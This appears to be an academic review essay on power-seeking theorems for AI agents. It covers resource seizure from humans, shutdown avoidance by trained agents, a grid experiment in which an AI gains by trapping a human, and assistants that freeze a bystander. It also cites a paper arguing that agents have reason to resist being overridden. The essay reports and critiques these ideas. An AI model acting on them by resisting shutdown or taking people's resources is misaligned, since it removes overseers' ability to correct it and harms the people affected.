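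The example compares trading with Joe to ignoring him, but not to taking what he has. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, an online article, gives an example in units of energy, which makes the missing comparison easy to add. A person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules to make a hamburger and 20 to make a video. If the person swaps a video for two hamburgers, the AI uses 10 joules to get a video instead of 20. But if the AI could take the person's 10,000 joules, it could make 500 videos.

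This is essentially how Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer Hall. Their agent trades when it would gain more from trade than from force, which they think is reasonable to expect as long as the machine isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole. Hall also sees the danger, warning that AI systems may differ in ability far more than people do, which could remove the evolutionary pressure to cooperate.

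Thompson (2025), an economist, is more hopeful. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* describes a hypothetical superintelligent AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc for its paperclips. People own the zinc, so the AI must buy or steal it. Suppose it gets 6 from buying, 10 from a theft that goes unpunished and −5 from one that people punish. If a theft costs people 8 and punishing it costs them 3, they will punish it, so the AI buys. If punishing it costs them 12, they won't, and the AI steals.

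Thompson then supposes that people can't punish the AI. If they can move to a rival AI's territory, the local AI has to limit what it takes or they will leave. If they can't move, a patient AI still leaves them enough to go on producing. If the AI has no long-term interest in them, they can refuse to make more than they need to live on. The AI can't steal goods that don't exist yet, so it has to pay in advance. People do worse in each case than in the one before, but they reach the worst outcome only if they can't punish the AI, can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted.

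The Bit Universe can't represent any of this, because a burned bit never grows back. Suppose an AI can take 60 units a year from the people of a region indefinitely, or seize everything at once for 500 units and get nothing afterwards. The yearly takings are worth 60/(1 − γ), which is more than 500 if the discount factor γ is above 0.88, so a sufficiently patient AI would leave the people in place. But if the AI could put machines on their land that brought in 200 units a year, replacing them would be better at any γ, and the more patient the AI, the more it would gain. Thompson's argument therefore holds only while people are the best available use of the land and energy they live on. That is a safe assumption about today's economy, but much less safe for a machine that far exceeds human abilities.

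### Abundance elsewhere

In *AI's Will Save Us All* (2015), the physicist Frank Tipler argues that there is no reason for conflict, because AI systems will have the whole universe to expand into. He says they will leave Earth behind, much as most of our ancestors left the East African Rift Valley.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that abundant resources elsewhere would not protect the Earth, because an agent can use the Earth as well as the asteroids unless stripping the Earth would take more resources than it yields. They find that implausible, since a square metre of land gets roughly 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on an average square metre holds about another 10⁸. That living matter holds only about ten days' worth of sunlight, so a patient agent would want the land more than the forest. Tipler's own comparison to the Rift Valley rather supports them, since people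 still live and farm there.

But their answer depends on how much the agent's goal requires. Suppose we add to the eight bits a third region of 100 bits, where nobody lives and to which the agent is indifferent. The agent can now set all of V to 1 without touching H, so Theorem 2 no longer applies, and any penalty for reaching H is enough to make the agent leave it alone. If V had 200 zeros instead of four, the agent could score 150 without H and 152 with it, so it would use up H as well. Abundance therefore protects people only from an agent whose goal is limited, or for which the small gain from H isn't worth the penalty for reaching it.

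### Ethics as a result of foresight

Mark Waser argued in 2008 that intelligence itself leads to ethical behaviour. His *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self* (2014) restates the argument as a reply to Omohundro, claiming that any agent with enough foresight will realise it can't disregard others for long before they turn on it. Hall's *Ethics for Machines* makes a similar point about honesty. The more intelligent minds there are around an agent, the more likely they are to discover its cheating, so an agent that looks far ahead has more reason to be honest.

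Both arguments hold only if others can act against bad behaviour. Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman raised this with Waser in 2010, asking what would happen if an AI were so powerful that people couldn't threaten it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make the same point with their model, in which an agent with a decisive advantage takes whatever action brings in the most resources.

Waser replies that many different minds do better together than a single immense one, so sociability must eventually be the more successful strategy, whether or not anyone can threaten the AI. But he admits that a badly designed AI could behave like a sociopath for long enough to be a problem. He proposes building in moral emotions that the AI can't remove, including an aversion to being without equals. In doing so he concedes most of what Benson-Tilsen and Soares claim, because if foresight were enough to make an AI sociable,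 designers wouldn't need to add the emotions.

### Thorstad's criticism

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) accepts the theorems but denies that they give much support to the fear that AI will disempower humanity. A later version of this working paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, omits the criticism. He describes the Bit Universe slightly differently, with energy only in the 1s and a score that adds up over time, but his objections don't depend on either change.

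Thorstad finds Theorems 1 and 2 plausible but not very informative. He says that he cares little about coffee beans and grinds them up every morning, and that nobody needs a theorem to predict that an agent with no concern for people will treat them badly. This is a little unfair, since Tipler had argued that such an agent would have no reason to bother us. But Thorstad is right that the fear is supposed to apply to a wide range of agents, including many that do care about people.

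The remaining result, Theorem 3, is about trade-offs. Moving resources is often harmless or even right, as when a government taxes a rich province to build hospitals in a poor one. The feared outcome is a trade-off so large that people permanently lose control of their future. Theorem 3 covers such cases only when the agent cares less about people than about what it would gain, and it does not show that an agent is likely to care so little.

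Thorstad also points out that someone, presumably the agent's designers, has to choose the weights. They could give H a large weight, and the agent would move resources into H from elsewhere. With eight bits, this happens when w is above 1, and the agent burns three of V's bits and spends most of the energy on H. But H ends up as 1 1 1 1, which is good for the residents only if they wanted 1s. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect designers to reward the wrong thing because human preferences are complicated, but, as Thorstad notes, their theorems don't show that.

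Philosophers and economists have long had ways to block extreme trade-offs, such as forbidding certain acts outright, capping the utility an agent can get, making it averse to risk, or giving priority to whoever is worst off. Thorstad doubts that a machine could be clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to use any of these. Benson-Tilsen and Soares might reply that a capable agent can understand a limit without having a reason to adopt it. They don't claim that all powerful AI is dangerous, and they recommend either not building agents that maximise a score or giving such agents goals that include what people value. The methods above are ways of doing one or the other.

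The disagreement is therefore mostly about how hard these remedies are. In one of Thorstad's simpler suggestions, the agent estimates the probability q that people would judge an act not to be a moral catastrophe, then multiplies the act's utility by q or q². This fails if the agent's goal has no upper limit. An act worth a million points with q = 0.01 still counts for 10,000, far more than a harmless act worth 100, and using q² only reduces it to 100, level with the harmless act. His other suggestion is to ignore any act for which q falls below a threshold, which works however much the act is worth, provided the agent estimates q well. But an agent could still strip a region through a long series of small acts that each pass the test.

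## Counting the reward functions that favour keeping options open

Benson-Tilsen and Soares gave their agent a score and worked out what the agent would take from each region. Alexander Turner and several colleagues instead fixed an environment and asked for how many of all possible reward functions a given action would be best. They published the final version of this work in 2021, and most later theorems about power-seeking build on it.

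### One final state or two

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left corridor leads to one final state, A, and the right corridor leads to a choice of two, B and C. The agent stays forever in the final state it enters, and only final states carry a reward. If the rewards are 1, 2 and 3, there are six ways to assign them to the three states.

| A | B | C | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | right |
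| 1 | 3 | 2 | right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | right |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | right |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | left |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | left |

Four of the six assignments favour going right. Any three different numbers would give the same result, because the highest reward is in B or C twice as often as in A. If the rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, going right is therefore best with probability 2/3.

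The agent can also expect a higher reward on the right. On the left it gets a single draw, which averages 1/2. On the right it gets the larger of two draws. Both draws are below x with probability x², so the larger one averages

∫₀¹ (1 − x²) dx = 2/3.

The probability that right is best and the average reward on the right are both 2/3 only because the draws are uniform between 0 and 1. If the draws were uniform between 0 and 10, the average would be 6.67, but the probability would still be 2/3.

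### POWER

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it with

POWER_D(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here s is the agent's state, γ is the discount factor, and E is the average over reward functions R drawn from a distribution D. V*_R(s, γ) is the total discounted reward from s onwards under the best policy for R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent gets that whatever it does next. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. A reward of 1 at every later step adds up to γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ), and the factor turns this back into 1.

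In the right corridor, the best policy collects the larger of B's and C's rewards at every later step, so POWER is 2/3 for any γ. In the left corridor it is 1/2. As with the rovers and the balloon, these figures depend on D.

Holding something adds little POWER if the agent could easily get it back. If an agent can move between two states in a single step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, holding a tool that the agent can put down or pick up in one step adds at most 0.01.

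The formula also assumes that the agent finds the best policy. By that standard, anyone who buys a lottery ticket has the power to win, since some policy picks the winning numbers. Turner and colleagues suggest replacing the best policy with the best one the agent knows, so that learning about the world increases its power. In their example, there are five final states, and to reach either of two of them the agent must pick one particular action from an astronomical number. If rewards are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, an agent that acts at random averages 1/2, one that can reach the three easy states averages 3/4, and one that can reach all five averages 5/6.

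An agent doesn't always do best by going where POWER is highest. Suppose a traveller can stay at a junction or settle permanently in any of four towns. With uniformly distributed rewards, the junction has a POWER of 5/6 and each town has 1/2, yet for four-fifths of reward functions the best plan is to leave the junction at once. Options are valuable because the agent can eventually use one. Turner and colleagues give another example, in which one step leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3, but the second step is best for twice as many reward functions.

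### What the theorems prove

To compare two states, Turner and colleagues list the futures available from each. For every policy, they record how often the agent would visit each state, with later visits discounted. F(s) is the set of these records for an agent that starts in s. It contains a copy of F(s′) if swapping some pairs of states turns every record in F(s′) into a record in F(s). In symbols, there is a swap φ such that

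φ · F(s′) ⊆ F(s).

If we swap A with B and the left corridor with the right one, "go left and stay in A" becomes "go right and stay in B" at the fork. The right side therefore contains a copy of the left, plus C.

"Most" has a special meaning too. Take any distribution D over reward functions and list every version of it that results from changing which state gets which reward. Then f ≥ₘₒₛₜ g means that, for every D,

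number of versions with f > g ≥ number of versions with f < g.

D can also be a single reward function. The six rows of the table are such a list for the three final states. The main results are these:

- If F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), then POWER(s, γ) ≥ₘₒₛₜ POWER(s′, γ) for every γ.
- Suppose the futures after action *a* contain a copy of those after action *b*, and the agent can enter either region only by taking one of these actions now. Then P(*a* is optimal) ≥ₘₒₛₜ P(*b* is optimal) for every γ.
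- When the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, the same holds for the sets of states or cycles in which it could end up. If it could stay forever in any of several states, then for most reward functions it won't end up in any particular one of them.

The proofs pair up reward functions. If a reward function favours the smaller set of futures, swapping its rewards along φ produces one that favours the larger set. Different reward functions always have different partners, so those that favour the smaller set can't be in the majority.

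For an observer who sees no reason to expect a reward in one state rather than another, this gives the weakest of Tarsney's three grades of convergence.

Turner and colleagues illustrate the last result with Pac-Man, a video game about avoiding ghosts in a maze. They keep the game's rules but discard its score and consider every reward function over the game's states. Going left means running into a ghost and staying in one "game over" state forever, while other directions leave thousands of long-run outcomes possible. For most reward functions, an agent that maximises its average reward therefore doesn't go left, even though few of those functions resemble the real score.

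This result is about where agents end up. It implies that a robot will tend not to idle forever at one exact spot in a room, but it may still pass through that spot. Shutdown is different because the agent can't leave that state, so an agent that tends not to end up there must also tend not to enter it.

The same reasoning can also favour caution. Turner and colleagues point out that optimal policies tend not to break a vase immediately, because breaking it would reduce the agent's options.

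### From staying alive to gathering resources

The proofs cover keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Extrapolating from these results, Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents. They say they don't yet formally understand when POWER-seeking agents would disempower others.

The firewood robot example shows that the conjecture still needs to require that a resource lead to more kinds of future than the agent would have without it. In the original model, the robot has two permanent occupations, working by hand and working with the saw. If we assign rewards to its states at random and γ is near 1, each occupation is equally likely to be better, so fetching the saw is best for only half of the reward functions. Fetching the saw leads to one permanent occupation, the same number as going without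 it.

Suppose instead that the saw lets the robot choose permanently between cutting firewood, making planks and clearing paths. Three of the four occupations now require the saw, so fetching it is best for three quarters of the reward functions when γ is near 1. So the conjecture is plausible wherever a resource leads to many lasting outcomes that can differ in reward. Like premise 1, this depends on the environment.

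Exact copies are also rare in practice. If the saw breaks on one day in a hundred, no swap of states turns steady work by hand into work with the saw. The third result then no longer applies, although the robot's choice has hardly changed. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular chance events make their conditions hard to satisfy, and they leave "almost similar" sets of futures to later work.

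### Decision-makers that can be retargeted

Turner and Tadepalli's result on agents that don't maximise rests on the same counting argument. The result covers any rule that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and chooses an outcome. Suppose there are n ways of rearranging the setting that each turn every choice from a small set into a choice from a larger set, and no two rearrangements ever produce the same setting. The rule then chooses from the larger set for at least n times as many settings as from the smaller one.

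The fork has two such rearrangements. Whenever A has the highest reward, swapping its reward with B's or C's makes right the best direction, so right is best at least twice as often as left. The result also covers a rule that involves no planning. The rule takes a number from 1 to 6 as its setting, and goes left for 1 and right for the other five.

Turner and Tadepalli apply this to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. The player starts with five possible actions: up, down, left, right and jump. An agent that picks the action with the highest reward will choose something other than down for four fifths of reward assignments. But if every action except down would kill the player, most reward functions over the player's eventual situation favour going down, because that keeps the player alive. Counting actions and counting outcomes can therefore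 give opposite predictions.

To study longer-term behaviour, they consider an agent that maximises the reward for whatever is on the screen at step 1,000. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it. If 50 were possible inside and 5,000 outside, at least 100 times as many reward functions would favour leaving as staying.

A learning program must also be able to leave the first room. DQN, from 2015, explores too poorly to get out, so no reward for the game's items can redirect it. A better program that can explore three more rooms might stay for a key or leave for a sword. If it stays because keys are worth more, swapping the two rewards will make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be easier to redirect, and will therefore produce agents that seek power for most reward functions.

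The Montezuma argument supports the claim that capable agents tend to explore, but provides little support for resources as subgoals. The items earn rewards directly, so an agent that leaves the room for a sword is pursuing its final goal. (By Turner and Tadepalli's own list of outcomes, the better program could also leave and finish with both items, so with positive rewards for each, an ideal learner would never stay.)

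### Goals that fit the training

AI developers don't choose reward functions at random, so Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider only goals that fit an agent's training. Their training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's action in each training state is the best one. For the agent that always found its coin at the end of the level, the set includes both a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end of the level.

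They then put the agent in a new state where it can shut down or continue, and assume that:

- the agent has learned a goal, which is a random member of the training-compatible set;
- there are finitely many states and actions, and no reward is negative;
- the discount factor is high;
- the agent can't get back to any state it saw in training.

Training does not constrain the rewards of the new states, so swapping those rewards always produces another goal compatible with training. Suppose the agent could reach a workshop in ten steps and stay there. At γ = 0.9, the discounted number of visits to the workshop is 0.9⁹/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 3.9. The agent collects the shutdown reward only once, so shutdown is best only if its reward is at least 3.9 times the workshop's. Swapping the two rewards then makes the workshop better than shutdown.

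If there are n places like the workshop, each goal that favours shutdown has n different partners that favour continuing. Ignoring ties, the agent therefore avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the goals, which is 90% with nine such places. The one-off reward makes shutdown less attractive than in the model of Turner and colleagues, where an agent keeps collecting a final state's reward forever.

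The assumption that the agent can't return to familiar states is unrealistic for most robots with an off switch, but if the agent's familiar work is rewarding, being able to return to it would only add to its reasons to stay on. The assumption that goals are chosen at random is a bigger problem, because the agent in the coin game carried over a preference for the end of the level rather than assigning an arbitrary value to every new situation. If learned preferences usually carry over in this way, how an agent values shutdown will depend on what shutdown resembles in its training.

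### Thorstad's three objections

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad argues that the theorems of Turner and colleagues don't support the claim that AI systems will disempower humanity. He first objects that they address a different claim. Avoiding shutdown would explain why people might fail to stop a machine already pursuing a catastrophic goal, but not why it would pursue one. Seeking POWER doesn't imply disempowering humanity either, since it could mean getting into the best position to save whales or drink green tea. He also cites Gallow's suggestion that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options by leaving fewer others to interact with.

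This is right about what Turner and colleagues proved, and they label the rest a conjecture. The robot with three uses for its saw shows how options and resources can be connected, but the calculation doesn't imply that the robot would want a second saw or everyone else's saws.

Thorstad's second objection is that the danger would be too easy to remove. Suppose the left corridor at the fork leads to shutdown, and the right corridor leads to two ways of staying active. Now add a third corridor to Dreamland, a network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. From any state in Dreamland it can move to any other in one step, and all it does there is count sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states, the agent has 100 places where it could stay forever. With independent uniform rewards, the best place is

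- in Dreamland 97% of the time,
- in the outside world 2% of the time,
- shutdown 1% of the time.

The corridor to Dreamland has a POWER of 97/98, compared with 2/3 for the corridor to the outside world. By the same reasoning that explained why Pac-Man avoids the ghost, most reward functions now lead the agent to Dreamland.

Thorstad offers the defender two replies. The defender could accept the result, but then designers could make AI safe by building a Dreamland. Or the defender could argue that a sensible agent would see that all these states are much the same and value them alike. Thorstad sympathises with the second reply but thinks it gives up the counting argument, which works only if the extra states count separately.

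If the agent values all 97 states equally, Dreamland counts as a single state. The outside world is then best half the time, and Dreamland and shutdown are each best a quarter of the time. But if the agent also values its two ways of staying active equally, each of the three is best a third of the time, and staying active has no advantage over shutdown. The result depends on how many differences between outcomes the agent's goal takes into account.

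A defender can still argue that real goals depend more on differences in the outside world. An agent that wants paperclips could end up with any number of them if it stays active, while all the different ways of counting sheep in Dreamland produce none. This is a good argument about agents that want to change the world, and it explains why they wouldn't want to build a Dreamland. But it relies on a claim about what goals are like, so it no longer follows from counting arbitrary reward functions. Tarsney argues more generally that power-seeking theorems that need substantial assumptions about goals or environments give only limited support to claims about a wide range of both.

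The third objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearranged versions of them. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing, blackmailing or murdering her. He values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to assign those numbers to the four outcomes, only six make helping her the best choice, but this doesn't mean he was lucky not to become a criminal. His upbringing and his capacity to learn what matters made some assignments far more likely than others.

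Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this, noting that some versions of a reward function may be more likely than others in practice because designers try to specify good ones. But they suspect it may be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Krakovna and Kramar go further by excluding goals that don't fit the training. The objection still applies to the remaining goals, because their theorem treats all rearrangements of the new states' rewards as equally likely. Thorstad's point is strongest for an agent with varied training and a good understanding of what its designers want, and weakest where training left the agent's goal undetermined.

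### How finely to divide the states

Critics also asked whether the results depend on how the modeller defines the states. If the modeller described Pac-Man's death as an enormous number of different states that look alike, most reward functions would favour running into the ghost.

Turner once accepted this objection but later rejected it. An agent's developers decide what it observes and which actions it can take, and those choices, together with the game's rules, determine the states. If the agent observes the game screen, and the screen looks the same after every collision with the ghost, then there aren't 5 googolplex death states, and any reward function over screens gives the same reward after every collision. Anyone who says there are that many is making a claim about the agent's design, which others can check.

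The tendency to stay alive disappears in an environment that keeps a complete log of the agent's choices. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons three times, and each sequence of presses counts as a separate final state. Four of the eight sequences begin with each button, so with random rewards each button is equally likely to be the best first press. This holds even if one button destroys the agent's body, as long as the log keeps recording what the agent would have pressed. All states at the same stage therefore have the same POWER.

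The critic who proposed the log thought it absurd that a passive record would stop the instrumental convergence thesis from applying. Turner accepted the calculation and concluded that most goals about such logs don't make any particular action worthwhile. He added that an ordinary security camera wouldn't have this effect, because a destroyed agent can no longer influence what the camera records. The critic replied that a full physical description of the world might contain the same information as a log, at least if the world's laws allow the past to be worked out from the present.

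They also discussed a chatbot whose states consist only of the text written so far. If nothing can stop it from writing, it can't gain or lose options, so most reward functions over text don't favour gaining control of anything. The critic was thinking of a chatbot rewarded for a customer's payments, which might get more reward by taking over computers. Both claims can be right because payments depend on the world outside the text, and a model that includes that world has different states and possibly different options.

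Turner's reply settles how to define the states for a particular agent, but not how to weight reward functions over those states. An agent might distinguish thousands of "game over" screens by the positions of the remaining pellets, but few goals would attach a separate value to each. The critic suggested giving more weight to reward functions with short descriptions, and Turner agreed that POWER can use such a distribution. This represents plausible goals better than treating every state's reward as independent, but someone would then have to work out which actions the simpler goals favour.

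### Turner's later reservations

In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) drew much stronger conclusions from the theorems than they establish on their own. He predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world, and estimated about a 70% chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years.

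In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his online introduction to the theorems, in which he calls the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objects that the post gives an unrealistic picture of what rewards do. In training, a reward changes the network so that some behaviour becomes more likely. This doesn't guarantee that the trained network will try to maximise reward, just as a dog given treats for sitting won't necessarily break into the cupboard where they are kept. A theorem about policies that maximise a reward function therefore may not describe a network trained with that function.

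This reservation concerns premise 4, that the agent plans well enough to recognize the value of resources and acts on it. The theorems still hold for ideal planners. They could still apply to a trained system that searches for plans and ranks them by their outcomes, whatever rewards it was trained on.

Turner thinks his work with Tadepalli has a better chance of applying to realistic agents, because it doesn't require optimal policies. In that work, the reward function can be just an input to the training process. If changing the rewards changes what the trained agent pursues, the counting argument can apply to the training process even if the agent never thinks about reward. But this requires training to be retargetable in the right way, and Turner and Tadepalli speculate that this holds for real-world agents.

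Krakovna and Kramar also allow the learned goal to differ from the training reward, but still represent it as a reward function that the agent maximises. Turner objected that this doesn't seem to happen in practice. A defence of their work conceded that reward functions aren't the best way to describe goals, and explained that the result assumes ordinary reinforcement learning and isn't meant for language models. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which relies on these theorems to argue that agents have reason to resist being overridden, repeats Turner's caution and leaves open the empirical question of whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as a cost.

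## Longer horizons and agents that share a world

The theorems about POWER compare two states only when the futures available from one contain a copy of those available from the other. In a small world, a computer can estimate POWER directly, whether or not such a copy exists. Harris and Suo (2022) did this in a series of experiments that ends with *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*. They gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1, computed the best policy for those rewards, and recorded how well it did from each state. They then averaged the results over many such sets of rewards to estimate each state's POWER.

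### One agent and its horizon

The smallest world was a 3 × 3 grid in which the agent could stay put or move one cell up, down, left or right. POWER was highest in the centre, from which the agent could reach any cell within two steps, and lowest in the corners, from which it could need up to four.

The second world was a maze with 31 cells. At a discount factor of γ = 0.01, a reward two steps away counts for 1% as much as a reward one step away, so the agent's POWER depends almost entirely on where it can be next. The best of k random rewards averages k/(k + 1), so POWER is about 2/3 at a dead end (where the agent can stay or leave), 3/4 in a corridor, and 4/5 at a junction with three exits. Harris and Suo found roughly the same POWER at every junction, wherever it was in the maze, as this calculation implies.

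They then raised the discount factor in stages to 0.99, at which a reward ten steps away keeps 90% of its value. The agent's position in the maze as a whole now mattered. From one junction the far corner was at least ten steps away, while from another every cell was within seven. POWER became concentrated in a few central cells like the second junction. The same thing happened in an irregular world of 220 cells, where agents valued local junctions when short-sighted and the middle when far-sighted.

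"Concentrated" is relative here, because each map's colours run from the lowest POWER to the highest at that discount factor. Neighbouring cells differ in POWER by at most 1 − γ, so two cells seven steps apart differ by at most 0.07 at γ = 0.99 and 0.007 at γ = 0.999. Very patient agents agree about which cell is best, but they gain little from being there because they can walk wherever they want. Position matters much more to them if something can stop them from walking back.

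### A human and a faster learner

Harris and Suo next put two agents in the same world, one standing for a human and the other for a powerful AI. For each pair of reward functions, they followed these steps:

1. The human learns its best policy while the AI moves at random, as if nobody had built the AI yet.
2. The human's policy is now fixed, and the AI learns its best policy against it.
3. Both agents follow their policies, and the experimenters record how well each does from every combination of positions.

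The human never gets to adapt to the trained AI. This represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that they seem not to learn at all.

The design measures two kinds of agreement separately. The correlation between the two agents' rewards, β, measures how well their final goals agree. The correlation between their POWERs across all states, α, measures whether the same situations are useful to both. For example, if two agents both want a house with a swimming pool, a large hole in the garden gives both of them high POWER.

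When the agents had identical rewards on the 3 × 3 grid, α was exactly 1 because they always earned the same amount at the same time. The human's POWER was slightly higher when the AI was in the centre and the human was in a corner (0.9206) than when their positions were reversed (0.9139), because the AI could make better use of the centre for both of them.

When the agents' rewards were unrelated, α fell to about −0.5. The human's POWER was now lowest when the AI was in the centre, so situations that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

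They also tried intermediate cases and found β had to reach about 0.2 before α rose to zero. *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* had already suggested such a relationship. It describes a proof that POWER is scarce in constant-sum games, where one player's gain is always another's loss, and proposes that scarcity in other games depends on how well the players' goals agree.

The figure of 0.2 depends heavily on how Harris and Suo mixed the goals. Each pair of agents had identical rewards with probability β and unrelated rewards otherwise, so at 0.2 the AI shared the human's goal completely one time in five. Goals that always overlap a little might give a different threshold. The AI and the human may also have highly correlated rewards but disagree about the state that matters most. If the AI's favourite state is the human's worst, the AI will head for it even if they agree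 about every other state.

### Where the conflict comes from

In the maze, with γ = 0.1 and unrelated rewards, α was about −0.54. In one comparison, the human's POWER was 0.680 when the AI was in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI was at a junction, with the human in the same place both times.

At this stage the agents could pass through each other, but they still affected each other because Harris and Suo attached rewards to pairs of positions. The human wants to be in a particular cell while the AI is in another particular cell.

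A calculation for very short-sighted agents explains most of the result. The AI knows what the human will do, so with m possible moves it gets the best of m rewards, wherever the human is. The human expects the AI to move at random, so it can only judge each of its own moves by the average of m possible rewards. The more moves the AI has, the closer together these averages are, and the less the human gains by choosing among them. The human does worse because the AI is harder to predict, even though the AI takes nothing from it. If the human has four moves, its POWER is about 0.67 when the AI has three and 0.65 when the AI has four, close to the measured values.

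If each agent cared only about its own cell, and they could still pass through each other, neither could affect the other's prospects. Each agent's POWER would depend only on its own position, and α over all 31 × 31 = 961 states would be exactly zero. The goals in the experiment are statistically unrelated, but they still give each agent a stake in what the other does. The experiment is therefore a fair model of two agents that want to arrange the same world differently. It is a poor model of agents that could ignore each other without loss, so the phrase "by default" is too strong when applied to them.

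### When one agent can block the other

Harris and Suo then added a rule that the agents can't occupy the same cell, which leaves 31 × 30 = 930 states. The table gives the resulting values of α.

| Discount factor | Agents can overlap | Agents can't overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

For short-sighted agents, the rule slightly reduced the conflict. Each agent now had one fewer move when they stood next to each other, so both had less POWER in those states. In the earlier comparison, the AI's corridor cell was next to the human, and the human's two POWER values switched order, to 0.640 and 0.651.

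For far-sighted agents, the rule made the conflict worse. The AI could trap the human in a dead-end corridor in the maze's upper right by standing at the entrance. The AI's POWER was highest when the human was in either of two cells inside the corridor and the AI was two steps from being able to block it. The human's POWER was much lower in those two cells. In a discussion of the results, Harris explained that the AI did better to keep its freedom than to stand guard, because blocking the corridor ties it to one place. The AI benefited from being able to trap the human, even though it would do so only for some goals.

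Harris and Suo noticed that this advantage appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9, although they didn't publish those measurements. A short-sighted AI has little reason to make two moves toward the entrance for a later benefit. A patient human also has more to lose, because the trap stops it from walking back to wherever it wants to be.

In the table, the longer horizon weakened the negative correlation when overlapping was allowed and made no difference when it was forbidden. Harris and Suo had thought that far-sighted agents might compete more as POWER concentrated in fewer cells. The longer horizon did give the AI a new way to benefit while leaving the human worse off, but the table doesn't support a general rule that longer horizons bring more conflict. The correlations don't measure how much POWER is at stake.

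### Gaining POWER and then spending it

One reader doubted that a paperclip maximizer should count as powerful on this measure, since it may be badly suited to any goal except making paperclips. Harris replied that its POWER would probably rise and then fall. It might first turn the Earth into computers, which would be just as useful to a maximizer of thumbtacks or safety pins. It would then use them up making paperclips, with each step leaving it less able to do anything else.

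The traveller who could stay at a junction or settle permanently in any of four towns is a small example of this fall in POWER. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the traveller has a POWER of 5/6 at the junction, with five places to choose from, and 1/2 after settling in a town. Even an agent stuck in one state therefore has a POWER of 1/2, rather than the zero that Harris expected a pure maximizer to end with.

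Harris proposed checking the idea by recording an agent's POWER at every step toward its goal. In the single-agent maze, POWER would fall only slightly at a high discount factor, because an agent that reaches its favourite cell can always leave. A better test would include an action the agent can't undo, such as burning fuel. A drop in POWER would then distinguish an agent that gathers resources to spend them from one that hoards them.

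### What a central cell leaves out

A central cell gives the agent more options, but the agent can't store or trade it. In the experiments that allowed overlapping, both agents could stand in the centre at once, so neither used it up. Harris and Suo give a better example of scarcity in a footnote about two friends playing Minecraft. Each friend may benefit from nearly everything the other builds, so that α is positive overall, but only one of them can mine a given block of gold.

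The random rewards have the same weakness as Gallow's random desires, because the value of one cell is independent of the value of the next. Harris and Suo suggest trying sparser rewards, with most of the value in a few states, because they think this is closer to how real rewards are distributed.

The AI is also an ideal planner with perfect knowledge of the human's policy. A reader asked whether two agents with the same goal might still arm themselves if neither could tell what the other wanted, and Harris agreed that the model is of little help in answering this. The experiments estimate which positions are useful on average across goals, so they bear on premises 1 and 2, but they don't test whether a less capable agent would notice the opportunity. Harris and Suo describe the results as examples of what can happen, chosen from hundreds of experiments.

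### Assistants that get in the way

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested a learned assistant in a 5 × 5 grid with walls, movable boxes, and a user and a bystander who each walked towards their own goals. The researchers measured the bystander's empowerment, or how much its actions over three steps affected where things ended up, and compared it with the bystander's empowerment when the assistant acted at random.

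They trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment, with 100 random layouts for each row.

| What the assistant could do | Trained for the user's empowerment | Trained for the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
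| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The definition counts any loss, however small, so a rate near 50% could arise even if training had no consistent effect on the bystander. The 96% rate is much harder to explain that way. The assistants with that rate repeatedly froze the bystander when it tried to move near the user, probably because its movements interfered with the user's route. The other assistants estimated the user's prospects by assuming that the bystander moved randomly, so they had less reason to freeze it. As in the maze, the effect of being able to restrict another agent depended on the learner's goal.

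An assistant could also harm the bystander by doing nothing. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and the assistant left the box there because freeing the bystander never helped the user. Yang and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant for both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's empowerment, the new reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned less.

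### Apples that run out

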